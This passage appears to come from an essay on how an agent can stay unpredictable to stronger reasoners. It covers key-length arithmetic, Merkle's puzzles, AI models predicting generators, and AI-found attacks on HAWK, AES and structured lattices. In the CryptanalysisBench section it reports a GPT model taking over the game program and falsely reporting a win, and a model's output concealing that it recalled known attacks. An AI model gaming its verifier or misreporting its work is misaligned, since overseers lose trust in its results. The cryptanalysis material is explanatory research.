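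An RSA modulus of 3,064 bits gives 128-bit security. By this formula, offsetting a trillionfold advantage in computing power requires about 5,600 bits, and offsetting a second trillion requires about 9,200. Decryption by schoolbook arithmetic takes time proportional to the cube of the length, so the first increase multiplies the user's work by about six. Matching a 256-bit AES key takes 14,954 bits and more than a hundred times the work of the 3,064-bit modulus. The added security is still worth the work for the user, but AES provides the same increase for only 40% more work. The RSA figures hold only against ordinary computers, since Shor's quantum algorithm factors efficiently.

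### Merkle's puzzles

In 1974 Ralph Merkle proposed a way for two agents that have never shared a key to agree on one in public without relying on factoring or any other algebraic problem. His method needs only a function that mixes its inputs thoroughly.

*Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody, 2008) describes a version of Merkle's protocol that uses a random function H on the numbers from 1 to n².

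1. Alice picks 10n of the numbers at random, computes H for each, and sends Bob the results.
2. Bob does the same with 10n numbers of his own.
3. They look for a result that appears on both lists. The number behind it is their key.

If n is a million, Alice and Bob each pick 10 million numbers out of a trillion. On average about 100 numbers appear on both lists, and the chance that none does is below 1/2^100. Eve sees which results match, but to find the number that produced one, she has to try about half a trillion numbers on average. Alice and Bob do on the order of n steps, and Eve does on the order of n².

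Research on schemes like this, in which the attacker's work is only a fixed power of the users', is called fine-grained cryptography. If Eve has A times the computing power of Alice or Bob, n must exceed A for her to need longer than they do, and the constants in this version raise that threshold to 20A. If A is a thousand and the users compute H a billion times a second, Alice and Bob could spend 0.2 seconds agreeing on a key that takes Eve 200 seconds to find. If A is a trillion, they would each have to compute for more than two days, and exchange petabytes of results, for a key that Eve could find in the same time. To make her take a thousand times as long as they did, each would have to compute for over six years.

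Merkle argued that such schemes improve with technology. If everyone's computers become a thousand times as fast, Alice and Bob can use a value of n a thousand times as large in the same time. Eve's work grows a millionfold, so even with her faster computer she takes a thousand times as long as before. The scheme gets weaker, however, if only Eve's computer improves.

Barak and Mahmoody proved that Eve can always break a scheme of this kind with a number of evaluations proportional to n^2, if Alice and Bob each evaluate the random function at most n times and rely on no other hard problem. Merkle's scheme is therefore the best possible of its kind, apart from constant factors. Before their proof, the best known general attack took about n^6 steps, which left open the possibility of a protocol that takes 10^9 steps to run and 10^54 to break.

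That proof and the analysis of Merkle's scheme both assume that H is perfectly random, which no real function is. Eli Biham, Yaron Goren and Yuval Ishai showed that a sufficiently strong one-way function can replace H while keeping nearly the same gap. The function must be harder to invert than the usual definition requires: even attackers that run for about the square root of the time an exhaustive search takes must almost always fail.

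A quantum Eve can search the n² numbers with Grover's algorithm in about n steps, which removes Merkle's advantage. Gilles Brassard and colleagues later found a protocol for ordinary computers that forces a quantum attacker to take nearly n^1.5 steps. To offset an advantage of A, n then has to exceed roughly A². For a trillionfold advantage that is 10^24, more than any laptop could manage.

### What a better algorithm would change

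These numbers assume that the attacker has no better algorithm than the ones here. Longer keys leave room for error, which Schneier gave as one reason for recommending 256 bits. For example, if someone found an attack on a k-bit cipher that took 2^(k/2) steps, a 256-bit key would still provide 128 bits of security, and the agent would need 80 extra bits instead of 40 to offset a trillionfold advantage.

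A polynomial-time attack would be far worse for the agent. If an attack took k³ steps to find a k-bit key, a laptop doing a billion steps a second could find a 256-bit key in about a sixtieth of a second, since that takes only 17 million steps. To offset a predictor's trillionfold advantage over the laptop, the agent would need a key 10,000 times as long, and the predictor would still find it in about a sixtieth of a second.

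## Experiments with AI models as predictors and codebreakers

A polynomial-time attack would defeat keys of any practical length, so the agent needs some idea of how likely a stronger reasoner is to find one. Researchers have gathered partial evidence by training AI models to predict the output of random number generators and asking them to break ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes. A model can succeed because the generator was weak to begin with, programmers made a mistake in the code, or the design has a flaw that experts had missed. If the agent uses a well-studied generator and programs it correctly, it mainly has to worry about flaws in the design.

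### Predicting simple generators

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on linear congruential generators. These generators turn each number x into the next by dividing a·x + c by the modulus m and keeping the remainder.

In the easier experiment, every sequence had the same modulus m, but the test sequences used values of a and c that weren't in the training data. A two-layer model learned to predict these sequences perfectly for moduli up to 2^32. In the harder experiment, the modulus was also new, and a six-layer model reached at least 60% accuracy for moduli up to about 2^16.

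A small example shows the pattern the models use. With m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, a generator that starts at 1 produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then repeats. Odd and even numbers alternate. The remainders after division by 4 repeat every four numbers (1, 0, 3, 2), and those after division by 8 repeat every eight. Tao and colleagues found that a one-layer model looks back by the largest power of two available (2, 4, 8 or more steps), copies the binary digits that have started to repeat, and then works out the rest. Its accuracy therefore jumps each time the number of outputs it has been given reaches a power of two. The number of outputs a model needs for perfect prediction grows roughly as the fourth root of m, so it doubles when m becomes 16 times as large.

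Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained models to predict permuted congruential generators. These generators hide the numbers produced by a linear congruential generator and output a scrambled, shortened version of each. NumPy, a popular library for numerical computing, uses one by default. The largest experiment used a modulus of 2^22 and a model with about 50 million parameters, trained on about 5 billion outputs. To reach 90% accuracy with modulus m, a model needed about ½√m outputs as input, which is 128 for a modulus of 2^16 and 1,024 for 2^22. For moduli of 2^20 and above, training did not succeed within the time allowed unless it built on training with smaller moduli.

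One of the tests closely resembles matching pennies. A linear congruential generator with a modulus of 2^16 revealed only the top binary digit of each number, which an agent could use as heads or tails. By the 256th digit, the model predicted the next one with 95% accuracy. A player with that accuracy would win 0.9 points a round on average.

### Why the theorems still hold

The theorems about pseudorandom generators cover those built from one-way functions, and the generators in these experiments aren't built that way. Plumstead's method could already predict linear congruential generators without knowing their constants. In 2020, Bouillaguet and colleagues published an attack on NumPy's generator that recovers the 128-bit state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time. The attacker must know the multiplier a, which the transformers don't need, but the transformers have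 only handled states of up to 22 bits. If the ½√m rule held at 128 bits, a transformer would need about 9 × 10^18 outputs.

Because of the square root, the number of outputs doubles with every two bits added to the state. This growth is exponential, so the method isn't an efficient attack in the technical sense, even against a generator that people already knew how to break.

The states in these experiments were also small. A 22-bit state has about 4 million possible values, and a laptop that tests a billion per second could try them all in about four milliseconds, given a and c. Even a generator built from a true one-way function would be predictable with a 22-bit seed.

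Tao and Barkeshli left cryptographically secure generators for future work. Their results still suggest that it is risky for an agent to invent its own generator, because the models learned hidden arithmetic structure without being given a description of it.

### Neural networks against real ciphers

Most modern ciphers scramble a message by repeating a similar step, called a round, many times. Researchers often study versions with fewer rounds, which are easier to attack. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network to help attack a reduced version of Speck, a cipher with 32-bit blocks and a 64-bit key. The network took pairs of ciphertexts whose original messages differed in a chosen way and classified each pair as cipher output or random. It is a learned version of the tests that define computational indistinguishability.

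In 2022 Emily Wenger and colleagues introduced SALSA, which uses transformers to attack the learning with errors problem. An attacker has to recover secret numbers from many linear equations, each slightly wrong. Several encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers rely on this problem being hard. Later papers in the SALSA series studied secrets made of only zeros and ones, or mostly of zeros.

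*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that both lines of work led to many further papers. But the best attack on Speck that it lists is a conventional one from 2023, which covers 14 of the cipher's 22 rounds and takes about 2^61 steps.

### The design of CryptanalysisBench

In Gohr's work and SALSA, researchers designed the attack and trained a network to carry out part of it. CryptanalysisBench tests whether general-purpose language models can both design and carry out an attack. Researchers at ETH Zurich, three other universities and Anthropic wrote it, and The Hacker News (2026) dates its release to 20 July 2026. Anthropic makes three of the five models in the main test.

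The benchmark has 191 tasks, each based on a different cryptographic scheme. Most of the schemes are unsuccessful entries in four competitions that NIST ran to choose new standards. Researchers have published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. Another four have known attacks that are too slow for the schemes to be included in that group. Fluri and colleagues found no published practical attack on the remaining 138.

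Each task is a game like those cryptographers use to define security. The model gets the scheme's source code and works in an isolated environment. A separate program holds the secret keys and answers only the queries the game allows. The model must submit an attack that runs without help, and a verifier tests it against new secrets. If the goal is to recover a key or forge a message, the verifier can check the answer directly. If the goal is to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains, the attack must win at least 17 of 20 games, which blind guessing would do about once in 800 attempts.

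The rule excludes lucky guesses but also misses smaller weaknesses. An attack with 60% accuracy would pass only about 1.6% of the time, even though that accuracy is enough to win steadily at matching pennies.

In the table, a scheme counts as broken if the model produced a working attack in at least one of two runs, with two hours for each.

| Model | Schemes with a known practical attack (of 49) | Other schemes at full strength (of 135) | Other schemes in any version, including weakened ones (of 142) |
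|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |

Models improved quickly between generations. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke only nine of the 49 schemes in the first column, and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none. Fluri and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

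### Faulty code and flawed designs

The five models broke 14 full-strength schemes that had no known practical attack or only a slow one. In ten cases they exploited mistakes in the code that the designers had submitted. For example, the code for a scheme called EMBLEM mistakenly filled part of the public key with zeros. A correct program would resist the attack. In two more cases the designers' instructions left out a precaution, so a programmer could follow them and still produce an insecure program. The other two schemes, SpoC and KINDI, had a flaw in the design itself. Fluri and colleagues believe that nobody had reported either flaw before.

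SpoC encrypts messages and detects changes to them. Its 128-bit version scrambles its starting state, which contains the key, before it processes a message, unless there is nothing to encrypt or authenticate. With two queries, one to encrypt an empty message and one to encrypt a one-block message, an attacker can work out the full internal state after a single scrambling. The scrambling is reversible, so the attacker can run it backwards to get the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently.

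KINDI is a public-key scheme for sharing a secret key. Such schemes usually guard against altered ciphertexts by re-encrypting the decrypted message and checking that the result matches the ciphertext received. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, relying on a mistaken proof that each shared key could come from only one ciphertext. A slightly altered ciphertext can produce the same shared key, and Mythos 5 recovered the private key from how the scheme responds to such changes.

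Neither attack solved the hard problem underneath the scheme. The SpoC attack works no matter how good the scrambling is, and the KINDI attack relies on an error in the argument connecting the scheme to its hardness assumption. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, found the same pattern with different AI agents. Eight published constructions failed, each because of a flaw one level above the assumption it relied on. One was a commitment scheme that wasn't binding, because its commitments could be opened to any message. A reduction protects the agent only if the proof is correct and covers the scheme the agent actually uses.

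Some models attacked the test instead of the cryptography. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the game and sent the verifier a false report that it had won.

### Weakened versions and production ciphers

Many full-strength schemes probably have no attack that could finish within a few hours. Fluri and colleagues therefore made easy, medium and hard versions of the 142 schemes by shortening keys, removing rounds or changing other settings. They aimed for the easy versions to take about 2^30 to 2^40 operations to break, the medium versions 2^40 to 2^60, and the hard versions 2^60 to 2^80. These levels are approximate because, for most schemes, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to suggest the settings.

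Mythos 5 broke 36% of the easy versions, 24% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Some of these attacks exploited mistakes introduced when the algorithms were weakened. For example, the last part of the message no longer affected the digest in one hash function. Counting only genuine attacks on the cryptography, Mythos 5 broke 38 easy versions and about eight hard ones. The other models each broke between 13 and 21 easy versions and about one hard version, mostly with textbook methods.

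Success on a weakened version may be poor evidence of success on the full scheme, because difficulty can rise very suddenly. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. The best attacks that Fluri and colleagues cite take about 2^16 steps for five rounds of AES, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven.

The benchmark also includes a challenge set with reduced versions of AES, ChaCha and five other production ciphers. For each, Fluri and colleagues chose the largest number of rounds with a known theoretical attack, one that would take more than 2^60 steps. None of the 14 full-strength breaks involved any of these ciphers. But the verifier accepts only attacks that it can run, so a model that cut the work for seven-round AES from 2^99 steps to 2^80 would get no credit, even though that would be a major discovery.

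### The effect of more time

Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks when given sixteen hours per task, up from 42 when given two. With the extra time, it also broke 21 of the other schemes at full strength, up from 12, but most of the additional breaks exploited faulty code.

With the longer time limit, Mythos 5 broke 57 targets, including weakened versions, that it hadn't broken with the shorter one. In about 49 of these cases, it had found the weakness within two hours and needed the extra time to write the program or finish the calculation. SIKE, one of the 49 schemes with known attacks, took almost nine hours to break with a method that Castryck and Decru published in 2023. The extra time helped Mythos 5 carry out attacks more than discover new ones, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a much longer run would find a new method against a well-studied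 cipher.

### Remembering or rediscovering an attack

A model that breaks an old scheme may be reproducing a published attack from its training data. When given FEAL-4, a cipher in many textbooks, the Claude models named the standard attack almost immediately. Models' output didn't always acknowledge this kind of recall. During one task, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed but that it had to work from first principles.

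Fluri and colleagues used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, to test models on an attack they couldn't have seen. In May 2026, Alex Biryukov and colleagues published a new attack on AIMer's underlying function that works when someone uses the same secret with many different public values. The models' disclosed training cutoffs were all January 2026 or earlier. Each additional public value gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so the problem is harder with fewer values. The human researchers' best method needs only 11 values and takes about 33 hours.

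Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 succeeded with 25 values, but no model succeeded with 15 or 11. No model found the human researchers' main idea, but the two successful models used a trick that isn't in the paper. They combined pairs of equations so that the secret cancels, which reduces the number of values required by simpler methods to about 24. Individual results in this test aren't very reliable, since Mythos 5 failed when it could request any number of values, which should have been easier.

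Fluri and colleagues also repeated the 49 tasks with a description of the published attack available to the models. Opus 4.8 rose from 36 successes to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. The models often didn't open the description, so these results don't measure how much they would gain by reading it. But the results fit the other evidence that the strongest models failed on these tasks mainly because they couldn't finish an attack in time.

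### Results from later models

In November 2026 the AI company MiniMax reported results from an internal model on the benchmark schemes that had no known practical attack. According to the company, the model found collisions (pairs of messages with the same digest) for the hash function Waterfall-256 in 0.045 seconds and for Blender-256 in under three seconds. It also recovered the shared secret of the encryption scheme LOCKER in two seconds.

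In July, the models had broken Blender and LOCKER only through mistakes in the schemes' code. MiniMax says its model broke the designs themselves. Many of the benchmark's schemes left their competitions early and got little expert attention afterwards, so surviving one generation of models is weak evidence that they will survive the next.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, used AI agents to attack two of the most heavily studied cryptographic designs: Keccak, the basis of the SHA-3 hash standard, and AES used as a hash function. The agents produced 13 practical results for less than $1,000 in model use, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. One result, a collision for six rounds of a smaller version of Keccak, solved a public challenge that had been open for 15 years. SHA-3 uses 24 rounds. Another was a collision for seven rounds of AES,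 which took about nine seconds on a laptop.

These collisions don't reveal any secret, but extending them to a full hash function would threaten the binding property of hash-based commitments. Liu and colleagues chose their own targets and reported what worked, so their results don't give a success rate like the benchmark's.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how models helped researchers find weaknesses in the signature scheme HAWK and in reduced-round AES. Models have also helped researchers find a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems. But as of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that AI had broken RSA-2048 or any other mainstream encryption standard, according to 南's *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (2026).

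## The record of broken assumptions, by people and by AI

Anyone who relies on a problem being hard is betting that nobody will find a shortcut. People have made such bets since the 1970s, and the record shows where shortcuts have turned up and how much damage they did.

### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time. The method works because both problems contain a repeating pattern.

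The powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 51 and so on when divided by 77. The 30th remainder is 1, after which the sequence repeats. Halfway through, at 2^15, the remainder is 43. Squaring 43 therefore gives a remainder of 1, so 77 divides 43² − 1, which is 42 × 44. But 77 divides neither 42 nor 44, so it shares a factor with each, and a fast procedure finds those factors, 7 and 11.

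An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the length of the repeating sequence. For a 2,048-bit number, that length can have hundreds of digits. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a superposition of many exponents. It then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which largely cancels the amplitudes of outcomes that don't fit the repetition. A few measurements are usually enough to work out the length.

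Nobody has built a quantum computer that can do this for real keys. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that the largest number a quantum computer had factored "without cheating" was 15, but warned against taking comfort from that. The attack also requires fewer and fewer computing resources. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a more efficient version that Google designed to break 256-bit elliptic curves, another common basis for public-key schemes. Google withheld the details and published a zero-knowledge proof that its circuit exists.

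An opponent with a large quantum computer could cheat in Blum's coin toss, solve Rivest's time-lock puzzles almost at once, and open its own Pedersen commitments to any message. It still couldn't read someone else's Pedersen commitment. The quantum attacks on these schemes exploit a repeating pattern that a well-made cipher doesn't have, and the best quantum attack known against such a cipher is Grover's search.

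### Replacements for RSA

In 2016 NIST began looking for public-key schemes that would resist attacks by quantum computers. In one candidate, SIKE, each party takes a secret walk through a huge network of elliptic curves and publishes where it ends. Each party also publishes what its walk does to certain points on the starting curve, so that the two walks can be combined.

In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a further round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to recover the secret walk from the extra points. According to Anthropic, the attack took an hour on a laptop. It runs in polynomial time, so longer keys don't help. It relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, 14 years before anyone proposed the design behind SIKE. Finding a path between two curves without the extra points still appears to be hard.

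Some claimed breaks have turned out to be wrong. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of the learning with errors problem, on which several post-quantum schemes depend. About a week later other researchers found a mistake in one step, and Chen acknowledged that he couldn't repair it. Specialists had no general argument that such an algorithm was impossible, so they had to search the paper for an error.

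Much the same happened in August 2026, when a paper claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. In this problem, the solver receives quantum states that each combine two numbers a fixed secret distance apart, and has to find that distance. Oded Regev had shown in 2004 that a fast solution would lead to fast quantum algorithms for certain lattice problems. The claim alarmed people for about a week, according to *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. An update to the episode's notes says that a later paper seems to have refuted the claim.

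### An attack on HAWK

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. In the signature scheme HAWK, the public key is a scrambled description of a very simple grid, and the private key unscrambles it. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. According to The Hacker News, it was the only lattice scheme among the nine that NIST advanced to the third round of a signature competition in May 2026.

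In July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK. The attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's lattice, a way of moving the grid so that it lands exactly on itself, as squared paper does after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who found a suitable symmetry, beyond the obvious ones, could exploit it, but they hadn't settled whether an attacker could feasibly find one for HAWK's lattice.

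Anthropic estimates that the attack reduces the work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers published as a target for cryptanalysts. The versions they proposed for use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, remain impractical to attack. The work still grows exponentially with key length, but the exponent is about half as large, so HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its security. That would remove much of its appeal, since its main selling point was efficiency.

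The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in model use. Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, found it especially concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined tools that specialists already had. Kani's theorem had similarly been available before the attack on SIKE.

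HAWK seems to have left the competition. ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* says that NIST pulled it, and a zkSecurity newsletter also describes it as no longer competing. Both accounts are secondhand, and they don't settle whether NIST removed HAWK or its designers withdrew it.

### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's other July result was a faster attack on AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven. The best attacks on this version store a large table of intermediate results and look for matches. One stage of the previous best attack had to try 256 values of an unknown quantity and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup replaces 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the new attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the old one.

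That is equivalent to eight to ten bits of key length, and the attack remains infeasible in practice. Green puts the work at 2^89 operations, after the attacker has persuaded the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. A laptop encrypting a billion messages a second would need more than a quadrillion years. A faster computer on the attacker's side would not shorten this step, because the owner's machine has to do the encrypting.

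The model at first declined to look for an attack on such a heavily studied cipher, on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher sent it a few short messages telling it to aim for publishable results and not to switch to another cipher. The model found the main idea three days later and finished the attack within days of that, at a similar price to the HAWK result. The attack takes 2^89 operations, which is too many for anyone to run, so it can't be checked by running code as the HAWK attack can. Two researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

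Anthropic also described preliminary work on other ciphers. The best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos Preview also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. Neither attack works on the full cipher, but the improvement for LEA is far larger than the one for AES.

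### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased research version of Claude. The most important one concerns two NIST standards, ML-KEM for setting up shared keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network.

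Both standards use structured lattices to save space and time. With ordinary learning with errors, hiding 512 secret numbers would take a table of 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers. In the smallest version of ML-KEM, the table consists of four square blocks, each 256 numbers wide. Within a block, every row is a shifted copy of the row above with some signs changed, so 256 numbers describe the whole block and 1,024 describe the table. The width of a block is the degree, n, and the number of blocks across the table is the rank, r. ML-KEM always has n = 256, and its three security levels have ranks 2, 3 and 4.

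The new quantum algorithm exploits this structure. According to Aaronson's summary, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), it runs in n^O(log n) time for any fixed rank, but its running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank.

Ignoring constant factors, including the one in the exponent, n^(log₂ n) is 2^64 for n = 256 and 2^100 for n = 1,024, whereas 2^n is 2^256 and 2^1024. Such growth, called quasi-polynomial, is faster than any fixed power of n, so the algorithm isn't efficient in the technical sense. But a designer who increased only n to make a scheme safer would gain much less than expected.

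The constants and the rank dominate at the sizes used in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, saw the results before publication and called the attack "galactic", a term for algorithms whose advantage appears only at absurdly large sizes. According to Martin, the group estimated that breaking even the lowest security levels would take far more than 2^1000 operations. A trillionfold increase in speed would reduce that exponent by only about 40. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) instead gives 2^1000 as the number of quantum bits the attacker would need, citing three researchers who had reviewed the paper.) Previously known attacks are much faster at these sizes, but they are also impractical.

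The group found no new threat from conventional computers to widely used lattice schemes, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* adds that the group expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they could ever extend it to the standards.

In a statement quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said it had tried and failed to make the attack practical. It still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available. But it called the result "a limited signal" that someone might later find weaknesses in structured lattices, and said its long-term confidence in them had fallen. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

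Much of this still needs checking. When Martin wrote on 1 December, no independent mathematicians had verified the proofs. Anthropic published versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean confirms that each proof establishes its formal statement, but somebody must also check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. According to Anthropic, only AI models had checked this. The review group described its own statement as an initial assessment.

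### Rumours about factoring

Two weeks of rumours preceded the papers. On 24 November Aaronson commented on his blog that he had repeatedly heard that OpenAI, Anthropic or both could factor in polynomial time. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he later struck out the comment and asked people not to cite him as confirming it. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), he wrote the next day that he was almost certain the companies had results that would break some current cryptography. He added that this fell far short of a fast factoring method.

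On 27 November Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, wrote that he had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough that posed no immediate danger to deployed systems. He had also heard endless rumours of more dangerous breaks, but nothing specific. The lattice papers fit the first description. In *Now It Can Be Told*, written hours before the papers' release, Aaronson (2026) said he still had no specific information about the more dangerous kind.

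The factoring rumour therefore remains unconfirmed, and the person most often cited for it has asked not to be cited. Google did publish a new factoring algorithm on 25 November, but it runs in sub-exponential time and has no practical use against RSA.

Public factoring records have advanced through long computations. In *Scientific American*, Hall describes the factoring of RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. By the formula Lenstra and colleagues used, factoring a 2,048-bit modulus would take roughly 90 billion times as much work.

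### How far the damage might spread

| Target | What the attack exploits | How the attack's work grows |
|---|---|---|
| RSA and discrete logarithms (1994) | Repeating powers | Polynomial, on a quantum computer |
| SIKE (2022) | Extra published points | Polynomial |
| HAWK (2026) | A symmetry of the lattice | Exponential, with about half the old exponent |
| Problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA (2026) | Blocks of shifted rows | Quasi-polynomial for a fixed rank, on a quantum computer |
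| Seven-round AES (2026) | Redundant table lookups | Fixed size, 200 to 800 times less work than before |

One reading of this record is that AI will gradually undermine hardness assumptions of every kind. The attacks on SIKE and HAWK used mathematics that was already in print, which suggests that someone patient enough could assemble more attacks from published results. Few people do this work, and models can do a lot of it cheaply. According to Anthropic, models went in one year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. Aaronson thought it would be "*astonishing* good luck" if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians unharmed.

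On another reading, structured problems will be broken while block ciphers and hash functions remain secure, and Green gives a reason to expect this. Public-key encryption needs a mathematical object that is easy to compute in one direction, hard in the other, and easy again for whoever holds the private key. People have found only a handful of such objects, and the regularities that make them useful also give an attacker something to exploit. The designer of a block cipher doesn't need such an object and can keep adding messy operations until no pattern is left. If an attack gets close to succeeding, the designer can add rounds.

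The second reading fits the record better so far. The first four rows of the table concern public-key schemes, and each attack exploits a regularity in the mathematics or extra information that the scheme required users to publish. The AES result is a constant-factor improvement in an attack on a weakened cipher.

But block ciphers and hash functions have no guarantee of security either. The result for LEA shows how suddenly an attack on a reduced cipher can become practical, and the collisions that Liu and colleagues' agents found for reduced Keccak and AES suggest the same. Researchers published a collision for MD5 in 2004 and one for SHA-1 in 2017. MD5 is no longer collision-resistant, but nobody has found a practical way to compute a message that produces a given digest.

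### Opacity without public-key encryption

This difference matters to the agent because it can stay opaque with any one-way function that survives, even one with no useful structure. The laptop agent could use its seed as an AES-256 key, encrypt the round number each round, and play the first bit of the result. This strategy doesn't depend on factoring or lattices. The predictor gets one bit per round and can't choose what the agent encrypts. Naor's commitment scheme needs only a pseudorandom generator like this one, so it would survive as well.

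If every public-key scheme were broken but one-way functions survived, we would be in the world Impagliazzo called Minicrypt. The players in Chicken could no longer replace their mediator with the encrypted conversation, and the two guards couldn't agree on a seed in front of their target. Agents could still sign messages, because signatures need only one-way functions. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes that the November attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA, a standard signature scheme built from hash functions.

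None of the attacks in the table comes close to showing that one-way functions don't exist. If they didn't exist, the agent would have to go back to tossing coins.

A commitment can also fail even when its hash function is unbroken. Before Anthropic released the lattice papers, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a digest of the main paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono recovered the title with the help of two AI models, essentially by guessing plausible titles until one matched the digest. The title was 16 words of technical language but still predictable enough to guess. Adding a long random string before hashing, as in the general's commitment, would have prevented this.

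### Combining, enlarging and replacing

An agent that doesn't know which ciphers will be broken can combine several. It could run three generators based on different designs, each with its own random seed, and play heads or tails according to whether the three current bits contain an even or odd number of 1s. A predictor then has to defeat all three generators. If it could predict the combined bits while one generator was still sound, anyone could use it to attack that generator by choosing seeds for the other two and combining the outputs in the same way.

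If each design had an independent 5% chance of failing, all three would fail with probability 1 in 8,000. The chances aren't independent, though, because one new method might break several ciphers at once. Combining designs therefore protects the agent well against isolated failures, but much less if AI makes all the underlying problems easier to solve.

Web browsers apply the same idea to public-key encryption. They usually pair ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, so an eavesdropper has to break both to learn the shared key. In June 2026 the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued for keeping such pairs. It quoted the official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, which said that the best known attacks did not use the lattice's structure. Five months later Anthropic had an attack that used this structure, though only in theory.

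Shor's algorithm would break the older half of the pair, so only ML-KEM would protect against an opponent with a large quantum computer. The review group therefore asked NIST to prioritise standardising public-key systems with more varied foundations, even if they are less efficient. Aaronson would have preferred unstructured lattices from the start, despite their larger keys.

A larger security margin is simpler. It can absorb an attack like the one on HAWK, which roughly halves the exponent in the attacker's running time, but no practical margin would have protected SIKE. The review group recommended the highest security level that each system can support. For ML-KEM that means a higher rank, and the computation needed for the new attack rises steeply with rank.

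When a problem fails completely, users have to replace it, and Joseph's *A Close Call* recommends planning for that before putting an algorithm into service. Replacement is slow, and MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports deadlines for US agencies that run from 2030 to 2035. Replacement also doesn't protect messages an eavesdropper has already recorded, including computationally hiding commitments that nobody has opened yet.

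Replacing a broken assumption also depends on learning that it is broken. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and the public in late July, but a hostile discoverer might tell nobody. In matching pennies, the agent can at least watch its own score. Against coin tosses, a predictor guesses right in about 500 of 1,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 16. A predictor that always won would be obvious within 20 rounds, and the agent could switch to fresh coin tosses. To stay within two standard deviations of chance, the predictor could guess right at most about 532 times, and would score only 64 points instead of 1,000.

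## What a stronger reasoner can learn without breaking the cryptography

Cryptography protects an agent's key, but most of what an agent does depends on its goals, resolve and habits. A stronger reasoner can learn about these by watching the agent, however long the key is. It may also get a copy of the agent, or find that a faulty program has leaked the key.

### Finding a threshold from behaviour

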